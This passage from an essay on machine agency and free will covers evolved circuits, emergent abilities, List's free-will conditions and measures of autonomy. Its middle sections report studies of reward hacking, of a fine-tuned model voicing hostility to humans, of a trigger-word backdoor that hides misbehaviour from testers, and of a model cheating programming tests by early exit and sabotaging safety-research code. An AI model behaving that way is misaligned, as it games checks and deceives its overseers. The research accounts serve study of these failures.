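The same 1,800 bits behaved differently a few cells away, so the behaviour depended on the patch of silicon as well as the design. A defender of premise 3, which attributes to the machine whatever nobody can trace to the designers, could therefore cite the 7% as support. But a violin's tone also depends on its particular piece of wood, and nobody concludes that the violin is an agent.

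### Oscillators that turned into radios

Bird and colleagues describe a later experiment in which the scoring method led to a surprising result. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a signal of a fixed frequency, from transistors and without capacitors. His test bed connected the components through about 1,500 programmable switches. Rewarding only oscillation at the right frequency gave the search nothing to start from, because randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

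Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when someone examined them with an oscilloscope. They seemed to be picking up radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplifying them. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate also increased their output voltage when someone's hand came near.

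Bird and colleagues call this the second system ever to construct a novel sensor, after Pask's. By Cariani's standard it has epistemic autonomy, since nobody had provided for a radio receiver or thought one would be relevant. It is also the clearest case of an unexamined consequence of the designer's measure. Layzell rewarded amplitude, and the circuits evolved into amplifiers. A longer measurement or a shielded room would probably have ruled the radios out.

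The two descriptions are compatible, because a circuit can gain a new sense precisely because its designer wrote a careless score. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use epistemic autonomy as a sign of agency. Machine-learning researchers now use the term "reward hacking" for cases like this, in which a system raises its score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. The search kept Layzell's circuits because they scored well. The circuits contained nothing that could represent the score, let alone plan to raise it, so they did not have the cunning that the word "hacking" suggests.

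### Abilities that appear with scale

A language model is a network trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives the correct next token a probability p, its penalty, or loss, is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Training adjusts billions of weights to lower the average loss. The tokens are fixed in advance, so the model never grows a new sense as Pask's dish did, but new distinctions could still arise inside it. Cariani allows for this in brains, where a newly formed group of neurons can work as an internal sensor. Whether a purely computational process can do the same is a question Bird and colleagues called undecided and controversial.

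Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drew attention to abilities that nobody had trained for separately. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not predict it. In one of their examples, a set of arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. This sense of "emergent" differs from those in the earlier sections because it compares systems of different sizes rather than a whole with its parts.

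Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump can come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵, while the average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
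|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The last column falls in a straight line as p rises. The middle column stays near the bottom for a long time and then climbs steeply, although the model has improved at a steady rate. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, and the sharp jump became a smooth improvement. They also surveyed BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They then made image-recognition networks show "emergent abilities" by choosing a harsh enough metric.

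Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual progress, and that the loss on some tasks was improving while the scores were still flat. A defender of emergent abilities can add that harsh metrics are often the right ones, just as knowing half the digits of a combination does not open a lock. A gradual change inside a model may therefore abruptly change what people can do with it.

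Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their training loss fell below a certain value, even when performance was measured with continuous metrics. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of the same size from different random starting points and found that some acquired an ability while others did not. The share of successful runs changed gradually as model size increased. A researcher who trains only one model of each size could therefore mistake a gradual change in the odds of success for a sudden breakthrough.

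In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that both camps rely on the wrong evidence. They say that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a few new variables can replace a great many detailed ones, as when pressure and temperature describe a gas without tracking its molecules. The shape of a curve of test scores, whether steep or smooth, does not show whether a model contains such variables. Researchers would have to find a compact mechanism inside the model that explains the ability. They also distinguish having a capability from being intelligent, which in their view involves solving problems faster and with fewer resources.

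*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that comes close to meeting this standard. The network learned to add numbers that wrap round at 113, like hours on a clock, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it. Its accuracy on new sums stayed low long after it had memorised the training examples, then rose sharply. The trigonometric mechanism had been forming gradually while accuracy was still low. A network can therefore develop a real new mechanism gradually even when its score jumps suddenly.

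As of 2026 the dispute is narrower but still open. Few people deny that many of the original jumps depend on the metric, or that some abilities are useful only above a threshold. They still disagree about whether large models contain compact mechanisms like the one in the small network, and whether anyone can forecast an ability before a model has it. The record on forecasting is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they re-examined.

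The training loss shapes the model, while the test metric affects only the results that testers see. A jump in scores that disappears under a different metric therefore shouldn't be attributed to either the machine or its designer. The ability itself comes from training. Text on the internet contains sums, and a model that can add will predict the digits after an equals sign better than one that can't, so the developers rewarded addition all along, together with everything else that helps to predict text. They may not have known when the ability would appear or how it would work, but the model hardly developed it independently of their training.

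### What a model learns from insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a more troubling result in *Emergent Misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. The resulting model wrote insecure code most of the time, as expected, but it also answered unrelated questions in ways that nobody had trained it to. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised dictators, and gave dangerous advice to someone who said they were bored.

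On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to human interests in ways like these. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The choice of questions affected the rate, which was about 6% on a broader set fixed beforehand. In a version published in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers reported rates of up to 50% for a newer model.

Two controls helped narrow down the cause. The researchers trained one model on secure code, and it showed no such change, so additional training on code was not the cause. They trained another on the same insecure code, but with user requests that asked for it for a computer-security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. The difference was that the assistant supplied the flawed code deceptively in the original training data and as a teaching aid in the control.

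Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model, one trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model was much more willing to help with such requests but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions, so the insecure-code model had not simply lost its safety training. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger word appeared. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

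Several groups have since tried to explain the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a search for patterns of internal activity that changed with the training. One pattern was normally most active when the model processed text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid the misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model learns from human writing what many kinds of character are like, and that training on the insecure code pushes it towards one of the nasty ones.

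Why did the training not produce a model that was bad only at code? Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, studied this with models trained on bad medical advice. They got a model to give bad advice about medicine and behave well elsewhere only by adding a penalty for any change in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became bad in general. This general solution fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable. If they are right, the researchers' score in the original experiment did not specify how the model should behave outside the training task, and training arrived at the solution that needed the smaller change to the weights.

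This makes emergent misalignment similar to the evolved radio. In both cases the score rewarded something narrow and allowed something else, and a better score that penalizes changes elsewhere prevents it. But Layzell's circuits picked up whatever signals were in the room, whereas a single change inside the model shifted its answers on many subjects in the same direction. In people, a disposition that shows up in the same way across unrelated situations is part of what we call character, so a defender of machine agency has a better case here than with any chip or dish of iron threads.

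An opponent can object that people wrote the novels, forum posts and news reports the character came from, but people also get much of their character from others. A stronger objection is that the hostile answers served no goal that anyone has identified. A model that gives hostile answers of various kinds to selected questions about a fifth of the time, and harmless ones otherwise, does not seem to be pursuing the enslavement of humans, even if it sometimes recommends it.

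In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where such cheating worked. One trick was to exit the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, including a tool for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. The sabotage looks purposeful, but whether the model had a lasting goal is a separate question, as is who would be responsible for the damage.

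The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The tests still rewarded the same tricks and the model cheated just as much, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. Like the users in the security class, the researchers had changed only what the behaviour meant in context, which changed most of what the model learned from it.

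## Whether a deterministic machine can have real choices

Training may give a language model habits nobody programmed, but the computer that runs the model is still deterministic, meaning that its present state and inputs fix its next state. The two-rule robot is deterministic too. If such a machine could not have done anything else, it does not seem to have had a choice. One reply is that this worry comes from confusing two levels of description.

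Suppose a delivery cart reaches a junction where the left and right corridors are equally good routes to the mailroom. Its program breaks the tie with an internal clock that counts milliseconds. The cart turns left if the count is even and right if it is odd. Someone who describes the cart only by its position, destination and sensor readings will assign it a single state, A, whatever the count. An engineer who can read the cart's memory will distinguish two states, a1 (even) and a2 (odd). Philosophers say that a1 and a2 both *realise* A.

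- a1 always leads to B, a left turn.
- a2 always leads to C, a right turn.
- A leads to B on some occasions and to C on others.

An outcome is possible from a state if at least one of the detailed states that realise that state leads to the outcome. Only B is possible from a1, but both B and C are possible from A. The cart's history therefore branches at the level of corridors and destinations, even though every physical step is fixed.

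In 2014 the philosopher Christian List challenged the argument that determinism rules out free will. According to that argument, free will requires more than one possible course of action, and determinism leaves only one. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, explains that List accepts the first premise and disputes the second. Determinism leaves only one *physically* possible future, but many different brain states can realise the same state of mind. If some of those brain states lead to different actions, then more than one action is possible for the person.

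A deterministic process can have more than one possible outcome under a description that leaves out some details. A coin that spins 20 times a second and spends half a second in the air makes ten full turns, so it lands on the same side it started on. At 21 turns a second, it makes ten and a half turns and lands on the other side. Nobody watching can tell the two tosses apart, so the description "a brisk toss, starting heads up" leaves both results open, although mechanics determines each one. Similarly, a Game of Life grid has several possible futures if the observer knows only how many cells are alive, and a description as vague as "a machine somewhere in Ohio" leaves almost everything open.

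Nobody thinks the coin chooses, so open futures are not enough for choice. They are also easy to get, because a vaguer description usually leaves more futures open. And they do not make a machine independent of its designer. The engineer who wrote the cart's tie-break rule specified both turns and can predict the next one by reading the clock. If some machines have choices and coins do not, the difference must come from something that compares the outcomes with a goal.

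### Treating a machine as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to tell which systems have goals. He distinguished the intentional stance, in which we explain and predict a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, from the physical stance, in which we work from its material state and the laws of nature.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List gives the example of asking one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and, the next day, asking another to go to King's Cross. Both times he arrives where he wanted to. The two journeys involve different brains and different movements of the wheel, so it would be extremely hard to state in physical terms what they have in common. But his arrivals are easy to explain if both drivers understood the request and meant to carry it out, and the same explanation predicts what a third driver will do.

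Dennett held that a system counts as an intentional system, by definition, if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. The coin does not qualify, because supposing that it wants to land heads adds nothing to what we can predict from the odds. Many people object that Dennett's definition makes agency depend on the observer. List avoids this by treating the success of the intentional stance as *evidence* that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not what makes them able to.

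List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies this method to machines. He has three conditions for free will, which he takes to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
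- **Causal control:** those beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

The conditions match distinctions that courts already draw. A judge attributes a planned crime to the criminal's free will, but not the harm a sleepwalker does by accident. Some philosophers would drop the second condition. Dennett's example was Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. We still regard him as having acted freely. List answers that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

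List tests whether an AI system has free will by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting the three conditions. In the abstract of his first version, List (2024), he used a stricter test, asking whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system this way. He does not claim that any particular product passes, and he explains in the newest version, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), that he wants to set out the criteria more than to settle whether any current AI system meets them.

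Critics of the first condition note that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or differently worded prompts, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. It may only be producing text that statistically fits its input. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that an accurate internal map of the world could help a model predict text, so training might produce belief-like states as a by-product. Whether this happens is largely an empirical question. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and times. This is decent evidence for something like beliefs, although an atlas also encodes where places are. Intentional agency also requires goals.

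List argues that the second condition follows almost directly from the first. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them, and picked one on that basis. Explanations of a machine's behavior in terms of its goals have the same form. Someone who asks why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction usually wants to know why it drove on *rather than* stopping, so the question includes an alternative.

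### Chess computers, thermostats and predictable diners

List argues that we should ascribe free will to a system only when viewing it as a choice-making agent explains it better than the alternatives do. Without this condition, far too many machines would seem to qualify, including a chess computer, which compares the legal moves and plays the one that scores best, and a thermostat, which "chooses" whether to turn on the heating according to whether it "believes" the room is too cold. But a rule that maps each chess position to the next explains the computer just as well without mentioning choices, and an even simpler rule covers the thermostat.

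The answer works for the thermostat but is less convincing for the chess computer, because writing out that rule without mentioning the score would require an entry for every position, and there are far too many positions to write down. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the score to define the rule, we may not have eliminated choice after all. He also says that if an AI system is too complex for non-intentional explanations to be feasible, we could ascribe choice-making agency to it as we do to people. Whether a machine has free will would then depend partly on what people are able to explain. A machine could lose its free will because people had developed better software tools, even if nothing inside it had changed. On List's realist reading, the tools would show only that people had misread the evidence.

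Another worry is that many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concluded from this that humans and robots collaborate, with the humans starting and supervising the work. List thinks initiative comes in degrees. He compares such systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance.

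List thinks that unpredictability is neither necessary for free will nor helpful to it. His friends can predict that he will order a soft drink in a restaurant because they know he dislikes alcohol, but the choice is still his. On List's account, unpredictability would often count against a machine's agency, since the intentional stance is justified only if it helps explain and predict behavior. If nobody could predict a drone's movements from any goals or beliefs, there would be little reason to say it had goals or beliefs. A designer who can predict what her machine will do from what it is trying to achieve has a better reason to call it an agent than one who can't make sense of its behavior.

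### Do goals cause anything?

Even if a machine has something like goals, its circuits alone may cause everything it does. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this point about minds in his causal exclusion argument, and it applies easily to the delivery cart. Suppose the cart reaches a second junction, where only the left corridor leads to the mailroom, and it turns left.

1. Voltages in the cart's circuits were enough to turn the wheels.
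2. We should not postulate more causes than an effect requires.
3. The cart's goal is not the same thing as those voltages, since other voltages could have realised it.
4. So the goal did not cause the turn.

List and Peter Menzies answered this kind of argument with an account of causation. They argued that a cause must make a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect would not have happened without the cause, and that the cause would have brought about the effect again in other similar circumstances.

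Suppose the cart's software stores the current destination in whichever of three memory slots is free. On this trip, "mailroom" is in the first slot.

| What might have been different | Which way the cart turns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Left |
| "Mailroom" in the second slot | Left |
| "Mailroom" in the third slot | Left |
| "Workshop" in any slot | Right |

The goal of reaching the mailroom passes both parts of the test, because the cart turns left with that goal and right without it. The particular pattern of voltages in the first slot fails the first part. Without that pattern, the software would most likely have put the same destination in another slot, and the cart would still have turned left. List and Menzies call this "realization-insensitivity", and it resembles Wilson's point about her thirst.

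A defender of Kim can reply that current in the motor windings still did all the pushing, and that the table only shows which cause is worth mentioning. That is correct if causing means pushing. But unemployment doesn't push anything either, and List thinks it would be absurd to call it unreal because it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics. Anyone who wants the cart to turn right has to change its destination, and moving the old destination to a different slot will not help. That seems a good enough reason to count the goal as a cause.

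Having higher-level causes is not alone a reason to call the cart an agent. A wiper has them too, since the length of its crank makes a difference to the blade's sweep, while the exact arrangement of atoms in the steel does not. A thermostat's setting also makes a difference to the heating. List's third condition requires the difference to come from *intentional* states, so it relies on the first condition, as the second does.

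The second and third conditions are also hard to combine. At the first junction, A is compatible with turning left or right, so the cart turns left because of the clock rather than because it is in A. A higher-level state leaves two outcomes open only where lower-level details affect which one occurs, and where they do, the state is not in control.

The two conditions might hold at different moments. While a diner reads the menu, soup and salad are both open to her, and once she has formed the intention to order soup, that intention controls what she says to the waiter. But something settled which intention she formed. If it was a detail of her brain that her reasons did not determine, it seems rather like the cart's clock. If her reasons settled it, then soup was the only outcome her state of mind allowed. Philosophers call a similar difficulty the problem of luck, and they usually raise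 it against people who think free choices must be physically undetermined.

List's remarks about Luther and the soft drink suggest a solution. Even if no brain state that realises his present tastes and circumstances ever leads List to order wine, he would still say that he could order it, because the best explanation of his order includes wine among the things on offer. An open option is then one that the agent can compare with others, whether or not its history really branches there. This idea suits machines well, since a route planner that always takes the shortest of six routes still compares all six. But this definition no longer relies on the example of a1 and a2, and it brings List close to the philosophers who redefine "could have done otherwise", whom he accuses of watering down free will.

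### Gebharter's calculation

Gebharter argues that the higher-level branching was never real. His model has three physical states, 0, 1 and 2, and a system that stays in whichever one it starts in. At the first two moments, states 1 and 2 realise the same state of the agent. At the third moment they realise different ones, so a physical difference that made no difference to the agent before makes one now. The agent's history seems to branch. If the chances of starting in 0, 1 and 2 are 20%, 30% and 50%, then the chance that an agent in the shared state goes the way of state 1 is

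0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%,

and the chance that it goes the way of state 2 is 62.5%.

In a deterministic world, however, the system starts in one particular state. Whichever of the three it is, that state has a probability of 100%, and the agent has only one possible future. Gebharter concludes that the 37.5% measures only ignorance of the physical state. That ignorance could explain why an agent *feels* free in a deterministic world, but List wanted to show that the agent *is* free. The argument relies only on physical determinism and the claim that the physical state fixes the agent's state, which List accepts.

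List can reply that Gebharter has answered a question about physics. Giving one physical state a probability of 100% amounts to asking what is possible given that state, and List has always agreed that only one thing is. List asks what is possible given the agent's state. Both get the mathematics right, but they disagree about what to hold fixed when asking what someone could have done. Gebharter holds the whole actual past fixed, including its physical details. That reading is hard to dismiss because List himself wants "genuine forks in the road", and a fork that disappears once the physical details are specified does not seem very genuine.

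Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, challenges List in the same way with an imaginary machine. The machine fires an atom at a slit, and a red light comes on if the atom goes through, or a green one if it misses. The physics is deterministic, but tiny variations between firings mean that sometimes the red light comes on and sometimes the green. At the level of the lights, then, either outcome is possible before each firing. Wright then adds a detector that measures the atom's velocity after release and shows that it will go through. Wright thinks it would be very hard to maintain that the green light could still come on this time.

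This machine makes no more choices than a tossed coin does. Wright uses the machine to support a claim about people. A woman in London thinks on Friday that she could visit a friend in Manchester on Saturday, but she stays at home. Wright asks how she could have gone if the laws of physics were always going to keep every atom of her body in London. List would say that "could" means one thing for the atoms and another for the woman. Wright answers that people don't ordinarily think this way, because they know they can't go anywhere without their atoms.

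Wright's detector is only a thought experiment for human brains, but engineers have something like it for computers. They can save a program's complete state, restore it and, given the same inputs, watch it do the same thing again. When a language model writes, the computer usually draws each token at random, using the model's probabilities. The random numbers generally come from another deterministic program, so the same starting number, or seed, gives the same draws. Two conversations with the same prompt and different seeds are a real case of a1 and a2. But if the seed alone determines whether the model recommends Lisbon or Porto, the model has chosen only in the way the cart chose its corridor.

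In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) set a language model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always chose the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Porter then gave the model moral dilemmas, added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure, and found that it adjusted its judgements to new information. Porter treats this as responsiveness to reasons, which Dennett considered central to free will and which does not require more than one possible future. Changing the reasons in the prompt changed the model's answers, but this does not establish that the model holds the values it cites, because such models learn from text in which people commonly revise their judgements.

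Wright's other complaint is that List's options may be enough to explain behaviour but not enough to justify blaming anyone. Social scientists may well need to assume that people have options in order to explain what they do. But an anthropologist can explain a ritual by people's beliefs about gods without showing that the ritual is justified. List replied in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the level of agents, so we should judge its conditions at that level. Wright did not think this answered his objection, because our ordinary idea of responsibility might still include a condition that physical determinism violates.

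### Who gave the machine its goals?

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, criticizes List for ignoring where goals come from. It adopts the philosopher Robert Kane's idea that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own goals. A developer gave the delivery cart its job, however cleverly it gets to the mailroom. On this view, List's conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without a human stepping in. Strong free will requires the system to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. The paper argues that such revision requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, and that no current AI has these.

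List had already rejected such demands. If free will required control over everything that ever shaped an agent's preferences, no human would have it, since nobody chooses their genes or their first teachers. A judge who holds someone to a contract does not ask whether that person controlled their entire upbringing. List also separates consciousness from free will. In his view, a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything.

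The critics say List's answer sidesteps the issue, since the origin of a goal matters morally. They have a point. Parents influence what a child wants, but they cannot write a goal into her as a developer can write one into a cart, and it is fair to ask whether a machine's goals can still be its own. But the critics' remedy does not solve Kane's problem. A system that revises its goals in the light of its values must have got those values from somewhere, and if a developer supplied them, the system is no more the ultimate source of its ends than before, even if it can feel guilty.

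*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also claims that List rejects emergence and treats higher-level descriptions as summaries with no causal force. This misreads List, who calls free will an emergent higher-level phenomenon and answers Kim by defending higher-level causes.

### A Minecraft player and an imaginary drone

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) goes further than List by claiming that some existing machines already have free will. He means *functional* free will, which one tests for by observing a system and asking whether its behaviour can be explained without assuming that it meets the three conditions. The two agents he examined, both built on language models, are Voyager, which plays the computer game Minecraft, and the Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day unmanned aircraft.

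Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make things from them. Its language model proposes a task, writes a short program to carry it out, and revises the program if it fails in the game. Voyager saves the programs that work in a library of skills. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes this process as a loop of setting goals, planning, acting, reflecting and revising. Voyager sets its own tasks, but its developers told it to discover as many different things as possible.

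Martela argues that both agents pursue goals, have real alternatives and control what they do. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes him as saying "we need to assume they have free will" to understand and predict the latest AI agents. He told ZME Science that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will". He thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient.

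The intentional stance works on Voyager. A player has to make a stone pickaxe before mining iron, so if Voyager has only a wooden pickaxe and its goal is to mine iron, an observer can predict that it will look for stone. Nobody could get that prediction from the weights of the language model. Dennett also described an alternative to both physics and free will, the design stance, from which people predict a thing by knowing what its components are for. A programmer who knows that one component proposes tasks, another writes code and another checks the result can also predict the search for stone, without ascribing beliefs or free will to the whole. To show that the assumption of free will is *needed*, Martela would have to show that it works better than this kind of explanation. List thought the chess computer failed on this comparison.

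A conceptual case study can show that a concept applies to a system if the system is as the author describes it. This is useful because it shows what the concept commits us to. If Voyager meets the three conditions and someone still refuses to call it free, that person must add a fourth condition or reject one of the three. But the study cannot establish that the description is true, and describing a system in terms of plans and decisions already largely assumes that it has them. The drone is an extreme case, since it has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. The Debrief notes that Martela studied only these two systems, though he thinks the approach applies broadly to today's language-model agents.

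*Interrogating artificial agency* argues that anyone judging whether a system is an agent must look at its architecture as well as its behaviour. This is fairly easy with Voyager, because its current task is a line of text that a researcher can edit. She could replace "mine iron" with "collect wood" halfway through and see whether the behaviour changes to match, which would test the first part of List and Menzies's account of causes. She could then test the second part by restoring the original task repeatedly, in different words each time. If Voyager kept pursuing iron however she phrased the task, that would support Martela's claim about control. If a new phrasing disrupted its behaviour as much as a new task did, the wording would be controlling the behaviour, not the goal.

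## How independence can be measured

Researchers in artificial life, neuroscience and AI have proposed several formal measures that might help rank machines by independence. Most use entropy and mutual information.

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among n equally likely possibilities has log₂ n bits, so a die has about 2.58. When the probabilities are unequal, the entropy is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all the possibilities. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because "heads" is usually the right guess.

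Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Learning that a fair die shows an even number cuts the possibilities from six to three, which reduces the entropy by 1 bit, from 2.58 to 1.58. *Conditional* mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another when a third is already known.

### Self-determination and the clock

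Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed a measure of how far a system determines its own future. An investigator divides the world into the system and its surroundings and records the states of both over time. The system's autonomy is then

A = I(next state; present state | history of the surroundings),

where I stands for mutual information. In words, it is how much the system's present state adds to a prediction of its next state, for someone who already knows what has been happening around it.

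A simple thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the room is below 20°C scores zero, because anyone who knows the room's temperature can predict what the thermostat will do. A device that tosses a fair coin at every step also scores zero, because its present state does not help predict its next one. Because random behavior scores zero, this measure has an advantage over tests based on surprise.

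A battery clock in a windowless cellar scores much higher. Suppose the investigator records only the hour it shows, from one to twelve. To someone who does not know the time, the hour has an entropy of log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. Nothing in the cellar reduces this uncertainty, but the current hour fully determines the next, so the clock scores the full 3.58 bits. A clock that also shows minutes has 720 states and scores 9.49 bits. But the maker foresaw, specified and intended every movement of the hands, and anyone can stop them by taking out the battery.

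Even a stopped clock scores 3.58 bits if it might have stopped at any of the twelve hours, because the hour it shows now is the hour it will show next. *Autonomy*, a research summary (Bertschinger, 2009), reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, but judging by the stopped clock, the memory need not do anything.

If the owner hangs the working clock by a window, its score falls to zero because the sun also shows the hour, although it doesn't move the hands. A robot that chalks arrows on the floor and later follows them would also get a low score, because the arrows it drew predict its turns. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the surroundings if the system fully controls them, and using only the mutual information between the system's successive states. When influence runs both ways, they offer a causal version of the measure, which requires already knowing what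 affects what.

Some cases remain unclear even then. One example is a lamp with a button that switches it between on and off. Each second, someone either presses the button or leaves it alone, with equal chances. Neither the lamp's present state nor whether the button is pressed is enough to predict the lamp's next state, but together they determine it. The lamp has 1 bit of autonomy under the measure that takes account of the surroundings and none under the measure that ignores them. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) mentions this pattern, known in logic as "exclusive or", as a standard example. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases causation cannot be attributed to the system or the surroundings alone. This casts doubt on the premise that whatever nobody can trace to the designers belongs to the artifact, because that premise assumes that behaviour can be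 divided among its sources.

An investigator also has to decide where the system ends. Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on gliders in the Game of Life, which keep moving into new cells. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) argues that measures based on correlations over time make the boundary hard to find because they do not separate the system's contribution from the environment's.

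The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a related measure, "G-autonomy", in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (2007). It works on ordinary recorded data and is adapted from Granger causality, a statistical method for testing whether one series of data helps to predict another. The investigator predicts a system's behaviour twice, first from the past of external variables alone and then with the system's own past added. G-autonomy is the logarithm of the first prediction's average squared error divided by the second's. If adding the system's own past cuts the error from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39.

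*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) adds a measure of emergence. A process is "G-emergent" to the extent that it depends on its underlying causes and is also autonomous from them. A flock would be G-emergent if the birds' past movements helped predict where the flock goes, and the flock's own past movements improved that prediction. Seth tested the measures on simulated flocks and on a model of predators and prey.

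Seth links G-autonomy to the idea of autonomy as "self-determination". By that standard, the pendulum of a grandfather clock is hard to beat. If x is its position at regular moments, then

x(next) = 2c × x(now) − x(before),

where c is a constant that depends on the time between readings. The last two positions predict the next one exactly, so the error drops to zero, and only the accuracy of the readings limits the score. A dog would score much lower, since its past is a far worse guide to its next move, but few people would conclude that the pendulum is closer to being an agent.

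### How much a machine could change

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different measure, empowerment, in 2005. Unlike autonomy, it concerns what a system can affect rather than what affects it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. This capacity is the maximum mutual information between the actions and the readings, over all choices of how often the agent takes each action.

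Suppose a delivery cart stands where four corridors meet. It can enter any of them, and its sensors reliably show which one it has entered. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the floor is so slippery that chance alone determines where the cart ends up, its empowerment is zero.

An investigator can also calculate empowerment over several moves. A robot on a large open floor that moves one square north, south, east or west at each step can end up on any of (n + 1)² squares after n moves. Two moves give sixteen sequences but only nine destinations, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Ten moves give 121 destinations, or 6.92 bits. In a narrow corridor, where the robot can only go forwards or backwards, ten moves give eleven destinations, or 3.46 bits. Researchers can use empowerment to steer a robot by programming it to favour positions where its empowerment is higher.

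A robot's empowerment score depends on its sensors as well as its motors. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that a box adds nothing to a robot's empowerment if the robot can push it but cannot sense where it is. An engineer could therefore increase the robot's score by fitting a camera, without changing anything the robot does.

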